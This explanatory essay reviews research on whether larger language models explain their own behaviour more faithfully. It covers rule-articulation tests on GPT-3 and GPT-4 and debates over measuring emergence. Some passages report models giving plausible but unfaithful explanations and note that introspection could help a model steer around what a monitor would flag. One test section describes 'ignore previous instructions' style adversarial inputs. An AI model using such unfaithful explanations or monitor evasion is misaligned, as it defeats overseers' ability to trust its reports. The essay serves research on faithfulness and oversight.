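# Is self-explanation an emergent ability of larger language models?

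## What is being claimed when self-explanation is called emergent?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next words of a text from the words before them. People can ask a model why it gave an answer, which rule it was following or what state it is in. A self-explanation is the model's own statement, in words or as an edited input, of what produced its behaviour. Several studies have found that small models explain themselves badly and larger ones do better. Some researchers call the ability emergent, meaning roughly that it appears as models get larger.

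In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short lists of words to label True or False, where the right label followed a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". After extra training, GPT-3 labelled every test list correctly for rules of this form, including lists the researchers had altered to trip it up, for instance by misspelling or translating the key word. But when they asked it to state the rule in plain English, it never got the rule right.

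A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Pretraining sets these numbers by having the model predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning, which GPT-3 received here, is extra training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples. While a model processes a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to infer facts from these activations, such as whether the word "lizard" has appeared.

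A probe may find a fact that the model's own words never mention. Sherburn and colleagues suspected something similar in GPT-3. They thought fine-tuning may simply have attached a linear classifier to the last activations, which would produce correct labels without giving the model anything it could put into words. They did not test this.

### Three things that pass under one name

"Self-explanation" most often means a model's explanation of its decision about one input. Suppose a model classifies "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses this sentence to show the usual forms of explanation. The model may write out its reasoning step by step, name "boring" as the word that mattered, or offer a counterfactual, which is a slightly altered input that would have changed the decision. Here, replacing "boring"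 with "great" would have made the answer positive. Counterfactuals are easy to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them edit texts in this way and then feeding each edited text back to the same model to see whether its label changed.

A model can also describe its own dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many inputs. The lizard test is an example of this. Researchers call that version of the task articulation, which means stating the rule one has used to classify a set of inputs. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews studies in which models could sometimes articulate a policy that they had learned only implicitly. A related task is predicting one's own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict,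 for example, the fifth word of their reply to a prompt, or which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after long reasoning. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

A third kind of self-explanation is a report on an internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studies such reports through concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuine report. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must not influence the report through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that text. Finally, the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words, though Lindsey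 offers only indirect evidence that this happens.

These conditions spell out what researchers mean by introspection, which is a report on one's own state or dispositions that depends on that state and not only on the visible text. A model has privileged access when it can use information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs cannot use. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats privileged access as necessary for introspection, and adds that the report must rest on a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess".

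Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another, because a model can reach a correct answer in different ways. A model asked why it called a review negative can give the reason most people would give. That reason is accurate if the model responded to the same words a person would, but the model needed no information about itself to produce it. Common sense helps much less when a model has to report a disposition planted by fine-tuning or an injected concept, because the prompt reveals neither.

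The lizard test falls somewhere between these. The labelled examples are in the prompt, so a careful reader could work out the rule without knowing anything about GPT-3. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their test therefore cannot distinguish a model that introspects from one that writes the most likely continuation, and that failing it is more informative than passing it.

There is direct evidence that a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weaker in another, even when the tasks look alike. In tests by Naphade and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of ten models both at predicting its own words (60.4%) and at predicting its own eventual choices (70.3%). But when each model was shown one of its own responses and asked which of five wordings of a question had produced it, Llama scored 42.2% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 60.7%. Lindsey found a hint of a similar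 separation inside the models. Two introspective behaviours were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Another behaviour, disowning words that somebody else had inserted into the model's reply, depended most on an earlier layer. Lindsey infers that different forms of introspection probably use different mechanisms.

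### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can sound right and still misdescribe the model. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a plausible explanation that did not match its behavior. The researchers gave the model a driving dilemma in which four men die if the car continues straight and four women die if it swerves. The model continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore follow the principle of not taking active measures. Under that principle, it should still have continued straight when the researchers swapped the genders, but it swerved into the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

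An explanation could also be faithful but sound absurd. Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that was asked to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. The model picked option B, "plausible", and gave a sensible reason about football. When the two options were swapped, it picked B again, now "implausible", and gave a different reason about football. A faithful explanation would presumably have mentioned the letter B, which readers would not have found convincing.

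Researchers cannot directly check an explanation against a model's reasons, so most tests of faithfulness examine behaviour, though not always the same behaviour. For Sherburn and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model's answers on a wide range of new inputs. Mayne and colleagues ask whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Kalyvas and colleagues count how often the model's edit flips its own label. A model might do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a claim that larger models are more faithful should specify the standard used.

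Plausibility is a poor substitute for any of them. Kalyvas and colleagues prompted models to name the key evidence before editing it. The models then more often edited words that human annotators had marked as important, but the edits changed the model's own label less often. Larger models generally write more convincing text, so a judge who rewards convincing explanations will see improvement with size whether or not faithfulness has changed.

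### What "emergent" can mean

The definition most people cite comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper traces the background idea, that a change in quantity can become a change in kind, to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". It measures scale mainly by training computation and number of parameters, which rose together in most model families of the time.

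An ability is called emergent when its score stays near chance as models grow and then climbs steeply, in a way that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the ability. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes one related to self-explanation, in which a model judges whether its own proposed answer is true. This became the better way to gauge the model's confidence only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size compared.

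Writers on self-explanation use "emergent" more loosely. Naphade and colleagues call introspective abilities emergent in leading closed models. Lindsey suggests that introspection may emerge alongside other improvements, and reports that trends across models are complex and sensitive to post-training. Such remarks could have three meanings, and different evidence is relevant to each.

**The ability improves with scale.** Testing this claim requires models of several sizes from one family, with the same post-training and the same questions. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in training can be mistaken for an effect of size. Kalyvas and colleagues compared models only within a family for this reason. Researchers must also check that the larger model is not just better at the underlying task, since a model that cannot label the lists has no rule to state. Findings so far lean towards improvement,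 but unevenly. Mayne and colleagues saw faithfulness rise steadily across six Qwen 3 models but found no clear trend among proprietary models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), performance on injected concepts generally rose with size, with exceptions.

**It appears suddenly at some scale.** Establishing this requires testing many closely spaced model sizes with a score that registers partial progress. A large gap between two models is not enough, because gradual improvement could produce the same gap. The best-known gap in this field, between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on stating rules, has another problem, which is that Sherburn and colleagues had to list GPT-4's size as unknown. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing metrics can produce apparent jumps where finer metrics show steady progress. Whether an ability that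 jumps only on the coarse metric should count as emergent is partly a matter of definition, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises it as a question.

**One possible claim is that small models cannot learn to explain themselves, however they are trained.** A single small model that learns the task would refute this, while failed attempts can only make it more likely. Wei and colleagues did not make this claim. They wrote that an ability first seen at a large scale might later be reached at a smaller one, and they gave examples. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where a LaMDA model with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had performed near chance. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first seemed to work only from 68 billion parameters, but another team later got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model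 with a different architecture. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an article by two of the same authors, lists ways other than scaling to gain such abilities as an open question.

Some tasks do have true size limits. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. To make the same case for self-explanation, someone would have to show that describing one's own behaviour takes more computational steps than a small model can perform. Early evidence suggests otherwise. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites Rivera and Africa, who trained smaller models to detect changes to their own internal states, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites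 studies in which smaller models latently registered injected concepts.

Some sceptics would reject all three readings. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when a model is asked to explain an answer, it only produces more text in the same way it produced the answer, without access to the underlying process. If so, scale can only make explanations more plausible. Concept injection is some evidence against applying this view to every self-report, because the model's report sometimes changes when the experimenter has changed only its activations.

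### Why overseers care

Asking a model about itself is easy because it requires no access to activations and the answer comes in ordinary language. But the answer may not be faithful. Anthropic raises this problem about its model Claude, whose written reasoning might show the actual steps to an answer or might be a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion. Mayne and colleagues point out that some safety methods depend on reading a model's stated reasoning, and that systematic unfaithfulness would let deceptive reasoning pass unnoticed.

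If faithful self-explanation comes with scale, it should become a better way to check models as developers build larger ones, even without special effort. If it depends mostly on training, developers will have to aim for it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that developers train models until their descriptions of their behaviour agree with the behaviour, and argue that the resulting models would be easier to audit. If small models cannot acquire the ability, overseers will need some other way to check them.

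A model that can report on itself accurately may also be harder to supervise in some respects. Lindsey warns that introspective awareness might enable more advanced deception. For example, Naphade and colleagues describe how a model that can foresee its next words could change course before writing anything a monitor would flag.

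## Can small models put into words the simple rules they follow?

Early comparisons of explanations across model sizes relied on human readers. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) gave models at most 48 worked examples of a task, then had them answer new questions and briefly justify each answer. The four tasks included answering common-sense questions and deciding whether a post was offensive. Crowdworkers judged whether each justification of a correct answer supported that answer, and their judgments gave each model a plausibility score from 0 to 100.

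Averaged over the tasks, a model with 200 million parameters scored 28.5, one with 770 million scored 37.6, and one with 2.8 billion scored 43.4. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 50.6, while explanations written by people scored about 76. The ability doesn't appear to emerge suddenly. Size isn't the only difference between GPT-3 and the smaller models, since GPT-3 came from a different model family and learned from examples in its prompt, whereas the researchers fine-tuned the smaller models.

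Stock phrases inflated some of the scores. The expected explanation for a harmless post was always "This post does not imply anything offensive", and even the smallest model scored about 95 on these posts. On offensive posts it scored 21, and GPT-3 scored 53. More accurate models did not always give more plausible explanations. The 2.8-billion-parameter model answered more accurately than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks, but GPT-3's explanations were more convincing on all four. The study did not test whether the stated reasons had influenced the answers.

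By 2023, the idea of a size threshold was familiar enough for a paper to state it as background. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *ZARA* that the ability to benefit from explanations "only emerges with large-scale LMs", and set out to help smaller models learn to explain their answers from few examples.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, came closer to this question by studying whether a model can put into words what it can already detect. At OpenAI, they trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story took place in a video game. Such a critique describes what is wrong with an answer but not how the model arrived at it, so it is at best related to self-explanation.

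Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The five models were not directly comparable by parameter count, so the researchers measured scale by prediction error after fine-tuning. They also measured how much the critiques left out. They had a model write two summaries, then picked the better one in two ways, first by the model's own yes-or-no verdict on flaws and then by how severe human readers found its critiques. On summarisation, the verdicts picked better summaries, which means the model had detected something that its critiques failed to convey. The verdicts' lead stayed roughly constant as models grew, because larger models could detect more flaws as well as describe more of them.

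That result did not hold for addition or reading-comprehension questions, where critiques worked better than verdicts. Saunders and colleagues also suggest a harmless reason for the gap in summarisation. A model might recognise an author's writing style and associate it with frequent mistakes, without having any particular mistake to point to.

### A test with a known right answer

It is hard to tell whether a model's explanation is faithful without knowing what the model was doing. Sherburn and colleagues, whose lizard example appears above, therefore first got a model to behave according to a known rule, then asked it for the rule. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 templates called rule functions. For example, "contains the word W" becomes a rule when W is replaced with "lizard". Some templates, such as "contains a digit", don't need a word filled in. Others combine conditions ("contains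 the word W and a French word") or depend on order ("words are in alphabetical order").

Each input is normally a string of five lower-case words or digits, labelled True or False. The prompt tells the model that the pattern is very simple and can be described in plain English. The researchers solved some of these puzzles by hand and found that 16 labelled examples were enough for a person to work out even the most complex rule.

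Ordinary examples can leave a rule ambiguous. If every True input contains "dog" in lower case, the rule might be about that exact string, or it might also cover "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore included 15 kinds of adversarial input, altered in ways likely to make a model answer wrongly. Some change the case of a word, misspell it, translate it ("cat" becomes "gato") or put a space in the middle of it. Others add formatting marks such as asterisks. The most effective kind replaces the input with an instruction to ignore the task and answer True, and GPT-3 answered wrongly 93% of the time.

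Adversarial inputs also expose shortcuts. A model that relies on some other feature of the True inputs may label ordinary lists perfectly but fail when the lists look different. Passing doesn't prove that the model uses the intended rule, as the researchers acknowledge. If the intended rule is "contains 'lizard'", a model following "contains 'lizard' or the made-up word 'zyrpluk'" would pass every test that doesn't include "zyrpluk".

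The dataset has two tasks that test whether a model can identify the rule. In the multiple-choice task, the model sees the labelled examples and two candidate rules, only one of which fits. In the freeform task, it has to write the rule itself. A freeform answer that differed from the intended rule could still count as correct if it described how the model actually labelled inputs. This matters for interpreting the low scores below, because a small model might have followed an odd rule of its own and reported it accurately. The researchers read 200 of the 480 freeform answers in their main comparison, including all those from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found no such case.

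### From Ada to GPT-4

The main comparison involved no training. Each model saw 64 labelled examples in its prompt, half of them adversarial, and then labelled a new input. For the "out of distribution" test, the researchers altered the new input in a way not found in the examples. They then asked each model to put into words the three rules for which it had labelled ordinary inputs best. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3, and all four, including GPT-3 itself, are base models.

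| Model | Parameters | Labelling, ordinary inputs (%) | Labelling, out of distribution (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Freeform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 95.83 | 82.15 | 51.04 | 0 |
| Babbage | not stated | 91.67 | 72.64 | 51.04 | 0 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 93.75 | 76.11 | 43.75 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 98.96 | 89.79 | 44.79 | 7.29 |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 100 | 93.12 | 100 | 71.88 |

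Guessing would give 50% in every column except the last, where it would give about 0%. With 96 freeform answers per model, Curie's score amounts to one correct answer, GPT-3's to seven and GPT-4's to 69. The multiple-choice scores may be more informative about the smaller models, because choosing between two written rules requires no skill at phrasing. Ada, Babbage, Curie and GPT-3 still did no better than chance on them.

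For the three smallest models, these failures are weaker evidence of an inability to self-explain than they seem. Babbage gave the wrong label to more than a quarter of the out-of-distribution inputs, so the intended rule was only a rough description of its behaviour, and a faithful explanation might have been more complicated. GPT-3, by contrast, labelled altered inputs almost as well as GPT-4 did but stated the rule about a tenth as often.

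Each model articulated its own best three rules rather than a shared set. This probably helped the weaker models, which could skip the rules they found hardest. The jump to GPT-4 may also come partly from the scoring or from GPT-4's post-training, and because GPT-4's size is unknown, the table can't show that the jump is due to parameter count.

### Training GPT-3 to explain itself

Sherburn and colleagues then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3, the largest model they could use for this. They first had to get it to follow more of the rules, because with 32 unaltered examples in the prompt, it labelled inputs with more than 90% accuracy for only five of the 29 rule functions. Rewording the prompt, adding solved puzzles and asking for step-by-step reasoning all made little difference.

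After fine-tuning on 300 labelling problems, the model was more than 90% accurate on 20 rule functions, up from five. The researchers then chose ten that it had learned especially well and trained it on another 500 problems with adversarial inputs. After this training, the model labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and adversarial inputs correctly for all ten functions.

They asked this model to state its rules in 200 freeform problems, and it got none right.

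The model may never have learned what sort of answer they wanted, so they fine-tuned it again on 500 problems with correct explanations. To prevent it from memorising the answers, they trained it on nine rule functions and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each function in turn. Accuracy stayed at 0% on seven of the ten. They ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions, leaving out two rule functions at a time so that the model couldn't find the answer by elimination.

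| Rule function | Multiple choice before training on explanations (%) | Multiple choice after (%) | Freeform after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W at least k times | 77.3 | 97.0 | 0 |
| Contains W | 59.7 | 95.2 | 5 |
| Contains W and W′ | 83.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Does not contain W | 16.5 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 64.5 | 85.8 | 0 |
| Contains W and a digit | 68.2 | 76.0 | 15 |
| Starts with W | 32.4 | 74.1 | 0 |
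| Does not start with W | 8.3 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Ends with W | 44.2 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81.1 | 49.6 | 40 |

Training raised average accuracy on multiple choice from about 54% to 79%. Nine of the ten rule functions ended above 50%, eight of them above 70%. The tenth fell to chance, even though it was the one GPT-3 could state most often in its own words.

A model that guesses gets half of these questions right, so the 8.3% on "does not start with W" in the first column means that GPT-3 systematically chose the wrong option. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model could answer multiple-choice questions by picking whichever option most resembles the inputs. Something like this might explain the trouble with negative rules, where the inputs that the rule marks as True lack the key word. If so, the later gains needn't reflect any self-knowledge, because GPT-3 may instead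 have learned to match a written rule to a list of examples better.

The wrong freeform answers were often close to correct. For inputs containing "throw" at least three times, the model wrote that the input repeats the word "throw" and contains the word "throw". For inputs ending in "sharp", it wrote that they contain "sharp" and a noun. It usually identified the right word but got the rule wrong, sometimes combining pieces of rules from its training. After GPT-4 paraphrased the training explanations to add variety, the model's correct answers on the "contains W" rule rose from one in 20 to three in 20, which could easily be chance. Adding written reasoning to the examples made no difference.

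To check how well GPT-3 had learned the rules, the researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training and then tested on it. GPT-3 still scored above 90% for all ten rule functions when they left out the "ignore previous instructions" inputs, but for only six when they left out inserted spaces and three when they left out formatting marks. So some of its success on altered inputs came from practice with those particular alterations, and the intended rule described its behaviour less exactly than the main scores suggest. That does not make the freeform answers accurate, since "Contains 'sharp' and a noun" does not describe a model that correctly labels ordinary inputs according to whether they end in "sharp".

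### How far the failure reaches

The labelled examples stayed in the prompt even after fine-tuning, so GPT-3 could have inferred the rule from them or drawn on self-knowledge to state it, but neither method worked.

Sherburn and colleagues are cautious about concluding that GPT-3 could never learn the task. Their ten rule functions give little variety, even with 500 training explanations, and the researchers write that they may not have tried hard enough. Later researchers have trained small models to describe themselves on related tasks. The experiments are also old, with most of the work finished by June 2023, and the team did not fine-tune GPT-4 in the same way.

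GPT-3.5, which is only slightly newer than GPT-3, gave a contrasting result. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on problems about whether combinations of hidden variables were odd or even. Each variable was 0 or 1, and the models had to learn the values from the training problems. When asked directly for the values afterwards, GPT-3.5 gave the correct one an average probability of 80%. Meta's Llama 3 8B also beat its baseline. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model something it can put into words, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning always just attaches a classifier to the end of the network. However, stating that a variable equals 1 is much easier than composing a sentence about word order.

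### Newer models and similar tests

No published study appears to have repeated ArticulateRules with current small models. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) comes closest to asking the same question, using a puzzle from psychology. Participants see objects of various shapes, colours and sizes and work out which ones count as, say, "wudsy". The rule might be "green or yellow", or "the same shape as the green object". The study gave this puzzle to language models but asked only GPT-4 to state its rules. The paper notes that a model with GPT-4's post-training could be expected to produce some rule of the right general kind.

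A thesis from Brown University, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), extended the test to open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B both did better than GPT-4. The smaller models stated rules poorly, even though they sorted the objects well when that was their only task. GPT-3 had shown the same pattern, but these models were newer and had also received post-training.

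These results are only limited evidence about the effect of size. The prompt asked each model to state a rule and label new objects in the same reply, and the thesis suggests that doing both at once may have overloaded the small models. The scores also aren't strictly comparable, because ChatGPT graded the open models' answers, while GPT-4's score came from an earlier study with a slightly different measure. But Llama 3.3 70B succeeded with fewer than half of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so 175 billion is probably enough to state rules of this general kind, even though GPT-3 struggled on the puzzles it was given.

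Models below a certain size may fail before they get as far as explaining a rule. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one model can pass a rule to another, using 14 models with between 1.2 billion and 73 billion parameters. The first model labels a set of texts according to an instruction. The second sees only the texts and labels, and writes an instruction that would have produced the labels. The study then applies both instructions to new texts and compares the resulting labels.

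Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer performed at chance even on mechanical rules such as "contains at least one question mark". They could not reliably follow such a rule when it was stated in words, so there was little point in asking them to explain how they followed it. In larger models, Spangher and colleagues looked at 1,270 criteria that people might use to judge texts, from how a joke ends to whether a story's world is coherent. Performance was still improving with model capability on 884 of these and had already reached its ceiling on another 321. On the remaining 65, many of which concerned social identity, it levelled off early. Even OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 did worse on these 65 than on the mechanical rules.

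The second model in this experiment describes labels that another model produced. The experiment therefore tests the skill of working out a rule from labelled examples separately from self-explanation. This skill improves with capability for most criteria, and it could let a model succeed at ArticulateRules without any knowledge of itself. Spangher and colleagues test a written rule by applying it instead of judging its wording, because the labelled texts contain traces of the original rule's vocabulary. A model can use these traces to write a rule that sounds right but is useless for labelling new texts. GPT-3's answers about "throw" and "sharp" have the same weakness.

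Among recent models, the ability to state rules is only loosely correlated with the ability to act on them. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) had models play text games with hidden rules and compared how well they could state those rules with how efficiently they played. The rank correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. The paper suggests that a model may sometimes succeed by retrieving examples it has already seen, in which case it might have no general rule to report.

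The nearest modern counterpart to the GPT-3 fine-tuning experiment is a post on the web forum LessWrong. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes training Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on several tasks, including an invented board game in which a piece can capture its opponent only when moving from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. Unlike in ArticulateRules, the prompt contained no solved examples from which to work out the rule. The models learned to choose good moves, but made up false rules when asked about those moves. Training them to reason in writing before each move didn't fix this. After that training, gpt-oss-20b could play the game well but still said it did not know the rules.

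Both models could sometimes explain a much simpler task, sorting numbers into increasing order. Even these explanations may have been guesses, since increasing order is the first rule most people would think of. Such guesses can be misleading. In another task, where the model had to look up two numbers and add them, it often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before any training.

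The training was also very narrow. A model that had learned to sort a list could struggle to insert one new number into a sorted list, so it may not have had much general knowledge to describe. Some commenters expected larger or newer models to do better, but the experiments did not include any large model that could settle the question.

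## Could the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 come from the way it was measured?

When Sherburn and colleagues asked models to put their rules into words, GPT-3 succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. An answer counted only if it gave the whole rule, so a nearly correct answer scored the same as a completely wrong one. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that strict scoring like this can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

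### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an answer has k parts, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each part right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^k. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%. Raising p by the same amount again, to 0.9, lifts accuracy to 59%.

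A model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues write this error as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The error is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the right token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Accuracy on a long answer of k tokens is p^k, which stays near zero for small models and then rises sharply. This formula treats errors in different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not really independent, but the resulting curves closely resemble the published examples of emergence.

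Small test sets make the effect worse. With 100 questions, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero, so the ability will seem absent. Testing only a few large models also hides how performance changes between them.

They checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and on that measure the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model got exact answers right more often than chance.

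Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other, the multiple-choice grade, gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

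They also produced such a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His paper is more cautious, allowing that language models may have emergent abilities and claiming only that some reported cases came from how the researchers reporting them analysed their results. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate", and objects to how Schaeffer and his colleagues counted them on BIG-Bench. They divided the full range of a model family's scores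 by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes, and looked for results above 100. The survey considers that cutoff very strict, and a strict cutoff would miss milder jumps.

### Rescoring the rule-stating test

Stating a rule also has several parts. To state "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", a model has to recognise that a particular word matters, identify it, see that it must be present, get the number right and avoid adding a false condition about position. We count these as five parts, though one could divide the rule differently. If we assume the parts are independent and equally hard, we can calculate p for each model from its score on its 96 written answers.

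| Model | Correct answers out of 96 | p if a rule has 2 parts | p if it has 5 parts | p if it has 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 69 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On the strict score, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about ten times as large as the step from Curie to GPT-3. It is less than twice as large if we assume five parts, but still more than three times as large if we assume two. The result therefore depends a lot on the number of parts, which nobody has measured.

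The two smallest models, Ada and Babbage, got nothing right, but they may still have had some ability. A model with a true success rate of 3% would get none of 96 answers right about one time in 20. With five parts, a 3% success rate corresponds to a p of about 0.50, which is higher than the estimate for Curie. The test is therefore too small to show whether Ada was worse than Curie at stating rules. A model with a p of 0.3 would state about one rule in 400 correctly, so a researcher would need over 1,200 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

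The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Sherburn and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 100% on one type of rule, so it must have scored below its average on some other types. A model may be able to express one kind of rule but not another, in which case its errors would cluster by type.

This reading can be tested. If GPT-3 gets each of five parts right with probability 0.59, about a quarter of its answers should have exactly one part wrong. Sherburn and colleagues saw many near misses from the fine-tuned GPT-3. For example, when the rule was that the input contains "oh" and "soft", it wrote that the input contains these words in alphabetical order. But they did not count how many parts each answer got right. They published their notes on the answers from the main comparison, so it might be possible to check the prediction without running the models again.

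The formula linking p to model size allows another rough check, which doesn't depend on the number of parts. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy should shrink by the same factor each time the parameter count is multiplied by a given amount. It shrank by a factor of 1.7 from Curie to GPT-3 and by a factor of 7.9 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If parameter count were all that mattered, GPT-4 would need at least 16,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 to fit the same curve.

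That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because it rests on Curie's single correct answer. It also uses Sherburn and colleagues' figure of 13 billion parameters for Curie. Schaeffer and colleagues list OpenAI's four available GPT-3 models as having 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which suggests that Curie had 6.7 billion. Using 6.7 billion would make the required size of GPT-4 even larger. Even if Curie's true success rate were only 0.1%, GPT-4 would need hundreds of times as many parameters as GPT-3. Strict scoring probably exaggerates the jump, but if the formula is roughly right, GPT-4 also benefited from something besides more parameters.

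### What else changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4

The jump could have several causes, and the comparison can't distinguish between them. GPT-4's size is undisclosed, and it may have been trained on more or better text than GPT-3. The comparison also includes no model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it can't show whether performance rose gradually or all at once.

GPT-4 had also received post-training, whereas the GPT-3 models were base models. A base model continues the text it is given, and it could continue a prompt full of labelled word lists in many ways. A model trained to follow instructions is more likely to answer in the form the researchers want. Sherburn and colleagues accept that this may explain part of GPT-4's success.

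Later OpenAI models, including text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were also tested on labelling inputs and did about as well as GPT-3. Both of these models had received post-training, but the published results don't include scores for how well they state rules, although this could have been tested too. Scores close to GPT-4's would make post-training a likely explanation for much of the jump, while scores of about 7% would make it a less likely one.

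Letting each model explain its own best three rules may have helped the weaker models, but it could also have helped GPT-4. A rule like "contains a digit" should be easier to put into words than one with two conditions and an order. If GPT-4's three rules were simpler than GPT-3's, GPT-4 would score higher even with the same p. It would be fairer to have every model explain the same rules, and to report results separately for the rules that all the models could follow.

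### Evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation

The jump in the multiple-choice results is harder to attribute to how it was measured. GPT-4 scored 100%, while GPT-3 and the smaller models scored at chance. Choosing between two options is a single decision, so the chance of a correct answer isn't a product of the chances of getting several parts right.

The multiple-choice grade can still hide gradual progress, because it counts only which option the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80% when A is right and 70% when B is right. If each option is right half the time, the model always picks A and scores 50%, even though its probabilities contain some information about the answer. A slightly better model might overcome this preference for A and score far higher. Sherburn and colleagues published accuracies but not these probabilities, so GPT-3 may have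 been closer to the right answers than its score suggests.

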